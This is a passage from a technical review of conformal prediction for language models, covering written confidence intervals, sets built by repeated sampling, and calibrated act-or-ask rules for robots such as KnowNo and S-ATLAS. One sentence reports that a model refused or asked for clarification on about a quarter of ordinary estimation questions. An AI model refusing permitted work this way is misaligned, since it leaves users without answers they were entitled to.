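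The paper proposes that a "perception tunnel" causes the overconfidence. The model's knowledge implies a spread of possible answers, but each reply draws on only a random slice of it, containing a share β of the probability. An interval meant to cover 99% of the slice covers only 0.99β of the whole. With β at 0.65, coverage would be about 59% at a 90% target and 64% at a 99% target, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage. If this is right, asking the same question many times should help, because each reply draws on a different slice. Epstein and colleagues prove that the ε/2 quantile of the lower ends and the 1 − ε/2 quantile of the upper ends would then converge on the correct interval, whatever β is.

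They present the tunnel as an assumption, and the experiments don't test it directly. The model may simply write much the same interval whatever level the prompt names, which would explain the coverage figures about as well.

All three commercial models were small and cheap even at the time. One of them is listed as Grok-3-mini in the text but as a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast in the table of scores, so it isn't clear which model produced the third pair of rows.

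### Written intervals from newer models

Larger and more recent models do better but still fall short of the requested coverage. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in the supply of silver. The models could search a fixed collection of news articles from before that period. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 79.1% of the answers, Grok 4 76.4% and GPT-5.4 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer versions generally had higher coverage than older ones.

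The newer models, at least, do respond to the coverage level requested in the prompt. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the level out of the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75% to 68%. In a separate test with targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, three models widened their intervals as the target rose, but not by enough, so their coverage fell further below the target at higher levels.

Coverage also depended on the size of the answer. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. A single conformal threshold would raise average coverage but leave that gap in place. Separate thresholds for different answer sizes could close it, but the user would have to sort questions by the model's estimate, since the true size isn't known when the question arrives. Exchangeability is a further problem for forecasts, because a threshold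 set on September's questions has to work on January's events.

Qin and Andriushchenko measured only the raw intervals. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* applied conformal prediction to fairly recent models, on 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs. Before calibration, Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals covered 43% of the true values and GPT-5.2's covered 20%. After calibration, coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. The threshold q̂ was typically between 2 and 5. Under the paper's formula, the calibrated interval extends q̂ original widths in each direction, so it is four to ten times as wide as the original, not two to five times as the paper describes.

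The calibration sets in that study were very small, with at most 30 questions per combination. For 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30th smallest score, which is the largest, so one bad estimate could widen every interval in its group. The paper recommends at least 15 questions per group, but a finite threshold at 95% requires at least 19.

The widened intervals are better if the model writes wider ones when it is less accurate, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all their models did so to some degree, but the degree varied widely. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had six leading models write full probability distributions for unknown quantities and found only a weak relationship between accuracy and confidence. Where that relationship is weak, conformal prediction can reach the target coverage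 only by making intervals wide for easy and hard questions alike.

A model asked to write its set may also fail to give a usable answer, which doesn't happen with token probabilities. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no valid interval for about a quarter of the questions, mostly because it refused or asked for clarification. DeepSeek's reasoning model, given a small reasoning budget, returned nothing usable for 89% of the questions because it used up the budget before answering. The coverage figures leave those questions out, so the guarantee applies only to the ones the model answered. A robot can't skip an instruction in the same way. The simplest fix is to decide before calibration that an unusable reply counts as a set containing every option, which keeps the guarantee for all instructions and sends those cases to a person.

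## Sets built by repeated sampling, and answers missing from the pool

When an interface returns only text, software can run the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. The model probably assigns a higher probability to an answer that appears in six of ten runs than to one that appears once. Counting requires neither token probabilities nor a written confidence. It also works for free text, where there are no lettered options.

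Different runs may word the same answer differently, so the software groups equivalent answers before it counts them. For short answers, it can compare the strings after removing articles and punctuation. For longer ones, a second model can judge whether two sentences are close enough in meaning, or whether each implies the other. Suppose a robot's planner runs ten times and, in various wordings, proposes heating the plastic bowl six times, heating the metal bowl three times, and going to the recycling bin once. Each action's nonconformity score is one minus its frequency, so the scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and calibration then works as usual. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, describe frequency as a widely used score in this kind of work.

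### LofreeCP

An answer's frequency in ten runs is a crude estimate of its probability. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate that it takes up to (1.96 / 0.02)² = 9,604 runs to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. They use 20 or 30 runs instead, arguing that conformal prediction only needs the answers in the right order. But ten runs allow only ten different frequencies above zero, so many answers tie, as they do with rounded confidences.

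Their method, LofreeCP, which researchers have also tested on robot kitchen tasks, adds two terms to separate tied answers:

score = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S

F is the answer's frequency. H measures how much the runs disagree on the question. It is the entropy of the answer frequencies, −Σ F log F, divided by the logarithm of the number of runs, so it is 0 if all runs agree and 1 if all differ. S is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most frequent answer, and the formula omits it for that answer. The user tunes the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on separate questions.

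In the bowl example, the metal bowl has a frequency of 0.3 and H is 0.39. Another instruction might produce four different actions with frequencies of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which makes H 0.59. With λ₁ = 0.5 and the similarity term left out, an action with a frequency of 0.3 scores about −0.11 for the first instruction and about 0 for the second. The entropy term makes it harder for any answer to enter the set when the runs disagree. Su and colleagues found that questions with high entropy more often had no correct answer among the samples, so the term can keep sets small on average. This is awkward for a robot, because disagreement between runs is a reason to ask a question, and the term could remove the second option that would have made the robot ask.

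The table shows average set sizes for Llama-2-13B on two collections of trivia and web-search questions. LAC and SAPS, the score that combines ranks with one probability, both used the model's probabilities.

| Questions | Target coverage | LofreeCP | LAC | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.74 |
| | 75% | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.80 |
| | 70% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| WebQuestions | 65% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 5.19 |
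| | 60% | 2.68 | 3.01 | 3.39 |
| | 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.86 |

LofreeCP did slightly better than the methods that use probabilities in five of the six rows, and worse at the strictest target on WebQuestions. It also did well when Su and colleagues measured coverage separately for each set size. At the 80% target on TriviaQA, its worst-covered size had 79.0% coverage, compared with 75.7% for LAC. In a separate test with 20 runs, adding the extra terms to the frequency score reduced the average set size from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

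The coverage targets in the table are low. A robot's user would be unlikely to accept a 35% error rate. The targets are probably no higher because many samples contained no correct answer.

### Frequencies and logits on multiple-choice questions

Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, compared sampling frequencies with logits, the raw scores behind token probabilities. They ran each of six open models 20 times on every question in four collections, then computed the entropy of the answers from the frequencies and, separately, from the logits. They report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

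| Questions | Entropy from logits | Entropy from frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MedMCQA | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.598 |

The two are practically equal, and neither is very good at spotting wrong answers. Yang and Liu take this as evidence that frequencies can replace logits. The evidence is indirect for prediction sets, because entropy is one number for the whole question and can't determine which options belong in the set. Yang and Liu plot coverage and set size for their conformal sets but don't compare the set sizes that frequencies and logits give at the same coverage.

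A difference could easily appear there. On Mariya's medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B often gave the right answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a 1% probability appears at least once in twenty runs only 18% of the time. Most answers this unlikely therefore tie at a frequency of zero, while logits can still rank the right answer above less likely ones.

### Calibrating when to stop

Methods with a fixed number of runs spend as much on easy questions as on hard ones. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, had earlier proposed calibrating the sampling itself. Their procedure draws one answer at a time:

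1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above λ₁. The quality score in their experiments was the answer's probability, adjusted for length.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set.
4. Stop if the confidence in the whole set has reached λ₃ or if the model has used up its budget of 20 draws. If not, go back to step 1.

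If every draw had the same known chance p of being acceptable, λ₃ could be a fixed number of draws, ⌈log ε / log(1 − p)⌉, which is seven when p = 0.3 and ε = 0.10. But p is unknown for a new question, so Quach and colleagues let the set's confidence be any function of its members and calibrate the thresholds. For this function, they tried the number of draws, the best quality score in the set and the sum of the quality scores.

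One quantile can't fix three thresholds at once. They therefore use Learn Then Test, a procedure that Angelopoulos and others published in 2021. The software tries a combination of thresholds on n calibration cases, counts how many sets contain no acceptable answer, and computes how surprising so few misses would be if the true miss rate were ε:

p-value = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ number of misses)

With 100 cases and ε = 0.10, a combination tested at the 5% level passes with four misses (p = 0.024) but fails with five (p = 0.058). If the software tested hundreds of combinations this way, some would pass by luck. To prevent this, Quach and colleagues use part of the data to rank the combinations by how promising they look, then test them in that order on the rest and stop at the first failure. From those that pass, they choose the one with the best balance of small sets and few wasted draws.

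The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, at least a share 1 − ε of future sets contain an acceptable answer. It assumes independent draws and applies to the one calibration set the user has, like the stricter level that Ren and colleagues computed from the Beta formula. Quach and colleagues tested it with δ = 0.05 on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average miss rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the quality scores produced sets less than half as large as a rule that only counted draws. The counting rule is the only one of the three that works without token probabilities, so a user without them would have had to accept the larger sets in that test.

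Sometimes no combination of thresholds passes, because even 20 draws too often fail to include an acceptable answer. The method then returns no thresholds, and the user has to allow a higher error level, allow more draws or find a better model.

### Splitting the error

A rule that selects from a pool can drop answers but can't add one that the model never generated. The overall miss rate therefore has two parts:

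P(miss) = P(not in pool) + P(in pool) × P(dropped, if in pool)

Suppose 8% of pools lack a correct answer. Coverage then can't exceed 92%, even if the software returns every pool whole, so a 95% target is impossible. A 90% target allows misses in 10% of cases, and pools without a correct answer account for 8 of those 10 points. The selection rule can therefore drop the correct answer in at most another 2% of all cases, or about 2.2% (0.02 / 0.92) of the cases where the pool contains it.

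LofreeCP gives missing correct answers an infinite score during calibration. If the correct answer is missing from 16 of 200 calibration pools, the other 184 correct answers have finite scores. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, so the rule drops only three of those 184 answers. For a 95% target, the threshold is the 191st, which is infinite. The software then returns every pool in full, but coverage is still only about 92%. The rank argument still holds because an infinite threshold admits every possible text, but the software can return only the texts in the pool.

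When the correct answer is missing from the pool, neither token probabilities nor better confidences written by the model help, because both only score the candidates that are there. KnowNo's "not listed" option can at least stand in for a missing action.

More runs make it less likely that the pool lacks a correct answer, but the improvement varies by question. If each run has an independent chance p of giving a correct answer, M runs all miss with probability (1 − p)^M. For p = 0.2, five runs all miss 33% of the time and 20 runs about 1%. For p = 0.01, the figures are 95% and 82%. After many runs, the questions still without a correct answer in the pool are mostly those the model rarely answers correctly.

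### ConU's assumption

Some methods assume that the pool contains a correct answer. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scores each sampled answer by its frequency and its similarity to the other groups of answers, weighted by how common those groups are. Each calibration question must have a correct answer among its samples, and the proof assumes the same of each new question.

With ten samples per question and a 90% target, coverage was between 90% and 100% for seven models on four collections of questions, and the average set held between 1.03 and 4.28 answers. The assumption may contribute a lot to this coverage. LLaMA-2-7B's most likely answer was right on 38% of the questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, yet its sets covered 100%, which would be surprising if the test had included questions for which all ten samples were wrong.

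ConU's guarantee therefore covers only questions whose pool contains a correct answer. For those questions, at least 90% of sets include one. If 8% of pools contain no correct answer, overall coverage could be as low as 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83%. A user can't tell which new questions have a correct answer in their pool, and Wang, Duan and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

Discarding calibration questions also changes what the calibration set represents. Wang, Kuang and colleagues warn that this is especially harmful when calibration and test questions come from different fields. They keep every question, as LofreeCP does, and accept that the method cannot reach error levels below a certain minimum.

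### A lower limit on the error level

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate that limit from the calibration set:

α_l = (number of calibration pools without a correct answer) / (n + 1)

Their theorem states that if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable and the user's error level ε is at least α_l, the sets contain a correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε. This condition is slightly too weak for their procedure. The software searches for a threshold at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε, and the number of misses can't be lower than the number of failed pools, so ε must be at least α_l + 1/(n + 1). In the example with 16 failed pools among 200, α_l is 16/201, or 8.0%, but the procedure requires ε to be at least 17/201, or 8.5%. With about 2,000 calibration questions, as in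 their main experiments, the difference is negligible.

The experiments tested five open models on six collections of questions, with 20 samples each. Coverage typically fell short of the target when the target error was below α_l, and met or exceeded it when the target error was above α_l. Changing the score changed the size of the sets but hardly affected their coverage. Additional samples lowered the limit by less and less, as the formula for M runs suggests.

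### Bounding the two errors separately

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, put a bound on each part of the error. For missing answers, they show that the chance of a failed pool is at most the expected value of

(number of failed calibration pools + 1) / (N + 1)

If the correct answer is in the pool, the selection step drops it with probability at most α, the error level for that step. The overall miss rate is at most the expected value of the first bound plus α. These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets, so they are weaker than the two-level guarantee in *Conformal Language Modeling*. That is partly why the first bound was tighter than the high-confidence bounds Hu and colleagues compared it with.

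The bound on the selection step needs an unusual assumption. Hu and colleagues calibrate on the scores of the correct answers to all N questions, including those whose pools failed, but the bound applies only to new questions whose pools succeeded. They assume that a new question's score is still exchangeable with the calibration scores. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because pools fail more often on hard questions. The mismatch is conservative, since including the failed questions can only raise the threshold and enlarge the sets.

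The rule may be too cautious, because an answer that was never sampled has a frequency of zero and so presumably gets the worst possible score, 1. If 8% of the calibration answers have that score and the user sets α to 2% to reach 90% coverage overall, the threshold is 1 and the rule keeps every answer in every pool. If missing answers scored infinity instead, as in LofreeCP, the rule could still remove a few unlikely answers at the same 90% target.

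Hu and colleagues also measured how often no sampled answer counted as correct. The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions where this happened, for two sizes of LLaMA 3.1.

| Model | Test for a correct answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 8B | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 8B | Each answer implies the other | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
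| 70B | Each answer implies the other | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Quadrupling the number of samples cut failures by about a third to a half wherever the test was reasonably strict, and using the larger model cut them by more than half. The definition of a correct answer mattered far more. With five samples, the 8B model's failure rate was 1.1% or 13.5%, depending only on how similar an answer had to be to the reference. A low limit on the error level may therefore just reflect a lenient test. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the automatic test is stricter than the user's standard. It doesn't carry over to a more lenient test, because the sets then reach their target by including answers that the user would call wrong.

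### The matchability ceiling

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows most clearly how far coverage can fall below the target. Azizi calls a question matchable if its reference answer matches one of the groups of sampled answers. Coverage cannot exceed the share of matchable questions. He tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on six collections of questions, with a 90% coverage target. He drew 50 answers per question, ten for each of five rewordings.

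The ceiling was below 90% in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, so the target could not be met in those cases. Coverage also equalled the ceiling in 16 combinations, where the sets kept every available correct answer. For Qwen3-8B, coverage was 81% on TriviaQA, 53% on PopQA and 37% on SimpleQA. PopQA has questions about both well-known and obscure subjects, and SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions.

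The SimpleQA sets averaged only 1.77 answers, and almost two-thirds of them lacked the correct one. The model gave much the same wrong answers across runs, so the small sets reflected its consistency. A robot that acts when its set contains a single option would have acted on that consistency.

Azizi states two guarantees. First, if the threshold is computed only from matchable calibration questions, coverage among matchable questions is at least 1 − ε. ConU's guarantee is of this kind, but Azizi states the condition explicitly. The second guarantee uses a classifier that predicts, from the question alone and before any sampling, whether the question will be matchable. If a share ρ of the questions it accepts are not matchable, coverage among the accepted questions lies between 1 − ε − ρ and 1 − ρ. With ε = 0.10 and ρ = 0.08, that is between 82% and 92%.

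The classifier was mediocre, with an average AUROC of 0.67. Coverage averaged 65% on all questions and 74% on the questions it accepted, still far below 90%. The improvement comes from selecting easier questions, since the classifier adds no correct answers to the pools.

With the same sampling budget, a larger model raised the share of matchable questions only a little, from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B. The strongest models of late 2026 should do much better on such questions, but the ceiling applies to them too. Pooling answers from several models may also help less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Azizi found that pairs of models agreed on whether a question was matchable 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% if their failures had been independent.

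### Letting the set include "none of these"

A set can also include an abstention marker, which stands for any answer the samples missed. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses such a marker and gives missing answers its finite score instead of an infinite one. The guarantee becomes "coverage or abstention" and holds for any system, even one that never produces an acceptable answer, because such a system can satisfy it by always abstaining. Coverage figures of this kind therefore mean little without the abstention rate.

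Azizi reports both. He trained a detector to judge, after sampling, whether the correct answer was missing, and counted an abstention as a success when the answer was in fact missing. By that measure, average coverage was 92% against a 90% target. The detector abstained on 46% of questions, compared with 88% for a rule based on how many answers had come up only once. About 43% of the detector's abstentions were on questions whose samples contained a correct answer. A robot that asked a person for help whenever such a detector abstained would reach its target partly by asking about instructions when the right action was already in its pool.

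## Turning a set into a decision to act or ask

In KnowNo, the robot acts if its prediction set has exactly one option and otherwise asks a person.

1. Software describes the scene in text. The prompt lists the objects that a detector has found, the person's instruction and a few examples from other scenes.
2. The language model proposes and scores next steps in the multiple-choice format, and the software keeps those that reach the calibrated cut-off.
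3. If one option remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise the software turns the set into a question and the person picks the correct option. If the set lacks the correct option altogether, the person stops the robot.
4. A low-level controller turns the chosen step into movements.

### From coverage to task success

In a task with one decision, if the set contains only the correct action, the robot carries it out. If the set also contains other actions, the person picks the correct one. If the set lacks the correct action, the task fails. Conformal prediction limits these failures to a share ε of tasks, so Ren and colleagues conclude that the robot completes at least 1 − ε of its tasks.

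Some coverage failures are worse than others. If the set contains only the metal bowl, the robot puts it in the microwave. If it contains the metal bowl and the landfill bin, the person sees two wrong options and stops the robot. Both count as failures under the guarantee, so the share of tasks in which the robot does something wrong without asking is at most ε and probably lower. A designer could let the person give the right instruction instead of stopping the robot, and the success rate would then exceed the coverage.

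The step from coverage to success needs three assumptions that calibration doesn't check:

- The person always answers correctly.
- The text describes the scene correctly.
- The robot can carry out the chosen action.

The last of these lowered the completion rate in the kitchen trials, where the robot had a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%. It therefore carried out about 87% of its correct plans. At that rate, it would have needed a correct plan about 97% of the time to complete 85% of tasks.

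The same argument applies to sets written by the model. They have the same guarantee as sets computed from token probabilities, provided that the cut-off on the written confidences is calibrated and the software treats an unusable reply as a set containing every option.

### Why a guarantee for each step is not enough

Clearing a table takes several decisions, and one wrong decision can ruin the task. Suppose there are five steps, and each step's prediction set contains the right action 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, all five sets contain the right action for their step with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

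That figure depends on the independence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each step is right 95% of the time, two independent steps are both right 90.25% of the time, while two steps that always fail together are both right 95% of the time. Five independent steps are all right about 77% of the time, but the possible range runs from 75%, if no two misses ever fall in the same task, to 95%, if the steps always fail together. Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, steps tended to succeed together, and multiplying the separate rates underestimated the success of longer runs. A real robot might therefore do better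 than 77% over five steps, but its step-by-step coverage doesn't show how much better.

One way around this is to divide the allowed error among the steps. If each of five steps has a 1% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss is at most 5%, however the misses are correlated. This requires knowing the maximum number of steps beforehand, and it leads to needless questions if the misses cluster in a few hard tasks.

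Even the 1% may not hold, because the steps of one task aren't exchangeable. Pooling every step of every task into a single calibration set gives no valid guarantee for any step.

### Scoring a whole task by its worst step

Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case. Whole tasks can be independent draws from one source even though their steps are not. For each calibration task, someone labels the correct action at every step, with each scene following from the correct actions before it. The score of the task is the score of its worst step:

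S = max over steps t of [1 − p(correct action at step t)]

If the correct actions in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the task's score is one minus the lowest probability, or 0.65. Suppose nine calibration tasks have scores of 0.28, 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.59, 0.67, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.93. For an 80% target, the threshold is the ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8th smallest score, 0.82, so the probability cut-off is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

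The rank argument now applies to entire sequences of actions. The sequence-level set contains every sequence whose actions all have a probability of at least 0.18, and it includes the correct sequence in at least 80% of new tasks. But the robot can't build this set when the task begins, because it hasn't yet seen the later scenes.

It doesn't have to. At each step it keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.18. The lowest of several numbers is at least 0.18 exactly when all of them are:

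min over t of p(yₜ) ≥ 1 − q̂  ⇔  p(yₜ) ≥ 1 − q̂ at every step t

The sequence-level set therefore contains exactly the sequences that take one action from each step's set. If the correct sequence is in the sequence-level set, the correct action for each step is in that step's set.

The guarantee holds even though the calibration scenes all follow correct actions, while a robot in use can make mistakes and end up in scenes unlike any of them. As long as each set contains the correct action, the robot takes it, alone or with help, and the next scene is of the kind it was calibrated for. The first set without the correct action already counts as a failed task, so the scenes after it don't affect the guarantee.

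The method needs no assumption about how the steps are correlated, because the calibration tasks reflect any correlation. With five independent steps and an 85% target for the whole task, each step's set would have to contain the right action about 97% of the time, since 0.97⁵ is roughly 0.85. If misses cluster in a few tasks, a higher cut-off is enough and the robot asks less. But the same cut-off applies at every step, so one step that is usually hard enlarges the sets at the easy steps too.

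The guarantee is also an average over tasks of all lengths. A ten-step task has more chances to go wrong than a two-step one, so coverage may be below the target for long tasks and above it for short ones. Setting a separate threshold for each length would fix this if there were enough examples of each.

The worst-step rule probably affects verbalised sets worse than probability sets. With bare lists, a task scores 0 if every list contains the right action and 1 otherwise. If each list contains it 95% of the time and the steps are independent, 77% of five-step tasks score 0. That falls short of an 85% target, so the threshold becomes 1, the set includes every option at every step, and the robot always asks. Written confidences allow a finer threshold, but a task's score depends on the lowest confidence given to a correct action, and a model may write 5% or 0% for many different options, while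 token probabilities rarely tie. A single correct action with a written confidence of 0% gives the whole task the worst possible score.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. This evidence is indirect because the agents stated their confidence about finishing the whole task, while a prediction set needs confidences for individual actions.

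### Several acceptable actions

Someone who asks for a soda may be equally happy with the Coke or the Sprite on the table. In such cases, Ren and colleagues treat the most probable acceptable option as the correct answer. If the model gives 0.50 to the Sprite, 0.30 to the Coke and 0.20 to a bag of chips, the calibration case scores 0.50. New sets then contain the most probable acceptable action, and therefore at least one acceptable action, at the target rate.

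If the set had to include every acceptable action, the score would have to be based on the least probable one. The same case would then score 0.70, because the Coke is the least probable acceptable choice. Scores like this raise the threshold and make all the sets larger. A doctor may want a set that includes every plausible diagnosis, but the robot's set needs only one acceptable action because the robot has to bring only one drink.

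This matters for models trained to write sets with methods such as Puri and colleagues' Multi-Answer Reinforcement Learning, which rewards a model for each right answer in its set and so encourages it to list both sodas. The robot would then ask a question whose answer doesn't matter to the person. Probability sets have this problem too, because a set containing the Sprite and the Coke looks the same whether or not the person has a preference. A written reply could add that either drink would do. The software could then act without asking, but the calibration would have to include that judgement too.

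In a task with several steps, the acceptable actions depend on what the robot has already done. If it must pick up a blue, a yellow and a green block in any order, there are six valid sequences, and picking up the blue block first rules out four of them. At each step, the calibration software takes the most probable action that is still acceptable. This leaves one sequence, which it scores by its worst step, as before.

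If the set contains several acceptable actions, the person has to choose the one with the highest probability, because the calibration sequences were built with the same rule. Ren and colleagues list the options in order of probability and ask for the highest acceptable one. A person who picks the action they like best may lead the robot into a sequence that the guarantee doesn't cover. A set written by the model could work the same way if the model ranked its options, but options with equal confidence would need a fixed tie-breaking rule, used both in calibration and in the home.

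### Missions with a required order

Some robot missions have rules about order, such as delivering a pen to a desk only after delivering an apple or a drink. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) expresses these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until", and describes each sub-task in ordinary English. Its system, HERACLEs, uses a conventional planning program to choose the next sub-task and a language model to choose the actions for it. In the main tests there were 17 possible actions, such as going to a location or picking up an object. This list is fixed, so the correct action can't be missing from the candidates. If the prediction set has several members, the robot first requests another sub-task from the planning program and asks a person for help only if there is none.

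The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the target share of missions, averaged over calibration sets. This guarantee assumes flawless execution, correct human help and a planning program that always finds a valid order if one exists. With Llama-2-13B and a 90% target, HERACLEs completed 93.3% of missions with a help rate of 9%. KnowNo, given each mission as a single English instruction, needed a help rate of 81%.

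Most of the difference comes from splitting the mission into sub-tasks. When Wang and colleagues wrote a four-delivery mission as four sub-tasks, the help rate was 10%. It rose to 35% and then 50% as they merged more deliveries into one sub-task, and to 85% when a single sub-task contained all four. The drawback is that somebody has to write the formula.

A language model can translate an English instruction into a formula, but it may get it wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, decide whether to accept each translation or withhold it, using only text. One model translates the formula back into English and another compares the result with the original instruction. The software also translates the instruction five times and checks how many of the formulas are equivalent. The average of the two measures is the score, and the threshold is the highest one for which

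(wrong translations accepted in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The guarantee is that the system accepts a wrong formula for at most a share α of all instructions. When GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic, which adds time limits, it got 42% to 55% of them wrong, depending on difficulty. With α at 10%, the system accepted 35% of all the translations.

This is encouraging for methods that work without token probabilities, but ties were again a problem. When Wang and colleagues used only the agreement among the five translations, so many wrong formulas shared the best score that no threshold could meet the 10% limit, so the system withheld everything. The comparison with the back-translation made the scores fine-grained enough for a threshold to work.

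### Teams of robots

If each of 15 robots has 28 possible actions, the team has about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions, far too many to score. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose in turn instead. Their system, S-ATLAS, includes the choices already made in each robot's prompt and builds a separate prediction set for each robot, so the person asked for help can see which robot needs it. A mission with three robots and ten time steps becomes a sequence of 30 decisions, which the worst-step method can handle.

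The guarantee applies to the whole team. If the robots carry out their plans without error, the team completes at least the target share of missions, on average over calibration sets. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the teams succeeded in 94.6% of missions and asked questions about 4.4% of decisions. The share of missions with at least one question would be higher, because each mission has many decisions.

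S-ATLAS can also change the order of the robots and try again before it asks a person. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee, because the order may vary in the calibration missions too. But trying orders until every set has one member is different from choosing an order at random, because it favours orders in which the model is confident, whether or not it is right. The calibration missions aren't selected this way. The 94.6% comes from tests without retries, so it doesn't show whether the guarantee holds with them. HERACLEs may have a similar problem when it switches to another sub-task because the model was uncertain about the first.

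HERACLEs used only 20 missions for calibration and S-ATLAS only 30, and the tests drew a new calibration set for each test mission. Redrawing the set fits a guarantee that averages over calibration sets, but someone running a robot would probably calibrate once. With 20 missions and a 90% target, the Beta formula gives coverage a standard deviation of about six percentage points, and about one calibration set in fourteen would give coverage below 80%.

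### Exploring before answering

An unsure robot can sometimes look around instead of asking. *Explore until Confident* (2024), by several of the KnowNo researchers, describes a robot that answers questions about a home, such as whether the television is on. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, gives a probability for each possible answer, and the multi-step version of conformal prediction determines when the robot can stop exploring.

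Under the worst-step rule, the correct answer stays in the set throughout the exploration at the target rate, so if the robot stops when one answer is left, that answer is right at least that often. Early views can cause problems because they may show only a hallway. The right answer stays above a low cut-off if the model spreads its probability evenly at this stage. But a confident wrong guess gives the task a very bad score, and many such tasks would lower the cut-off so far that robots would explore much longer than necessary.

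*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of exploration to two or three robots that each have their own questions to answer and share what they see. A language model judges whether an object in view is what another robot is looking for, or a sign that it is nearby. The software sends a message only if the model's probability for that judgement is above a cut-off set using calibration data.

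CommCP doesn't guarantee that the robots answer correctly, because it calibrates only their messages. The rule that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't give the messages the usual coverage guarantee either. They set the cut-off at the 60th percentile of the calibration probabilities for objects that match the target and at the 82nd percentile for related objects, but a prediction set with high coverage needs a cut-off near the bottom of the distribution. CommCP's cut-offs would let through only about 40% and 18% of comparable new cases, so the method works as a filter for strong messages.

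The filter still helped. Two robots with CommCP answered 68% of questions correctly in half the time a simple exploration method without communication took to reach 65%. Without the filter, they did about as well as robots that each ran a version of *Explore until Confident* without communicating, and those robots did worse than the simple method.

HERACLEs, S-ATLAS and CommCP all take their scores from the model's own probabilities. CommCP used Llama-3-8B because stronger closed models such as GPT-4V didn't provide the probabilities it needed. Written confidences would have allowed a stronger model, and the filter seems a good place to try them because it makes no use of high coverage.

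### New homes and new users

In a new home, unfamiliar objects or more clutter may lower the probabilities of the correct actions, so that the old cut-off excludes them too often. A new user can cause a problem that no check on the input could reveal. In one of KnowNo's experiments, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts and Skittles. For someone with the opposite tastes, the same scene and instruction would have a different correct answer.

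Ren and colleagues propose that the robot collect its calibration examples with its actual user, who would say what they really wanted each time. This deals with both problems, but few households are likely to spend hours labelling examples.

Few studies have tested such shifts. CoFineLLM kept its coverage in a grid world with new objects, but its sets already covered far more than the target before the shift. In SCP-NL2TL, Wang and colleagues tested changes in instruction difficulty, but not in homes or users. With a threshold set on medium-difficulty instructions and a 10% limit, the system accepted wrong formulas for 12.3% of the hardest instructions. The shift may not be the cause, because the rate for new medium-difficulty instructions was 12.5% in the same experiment.

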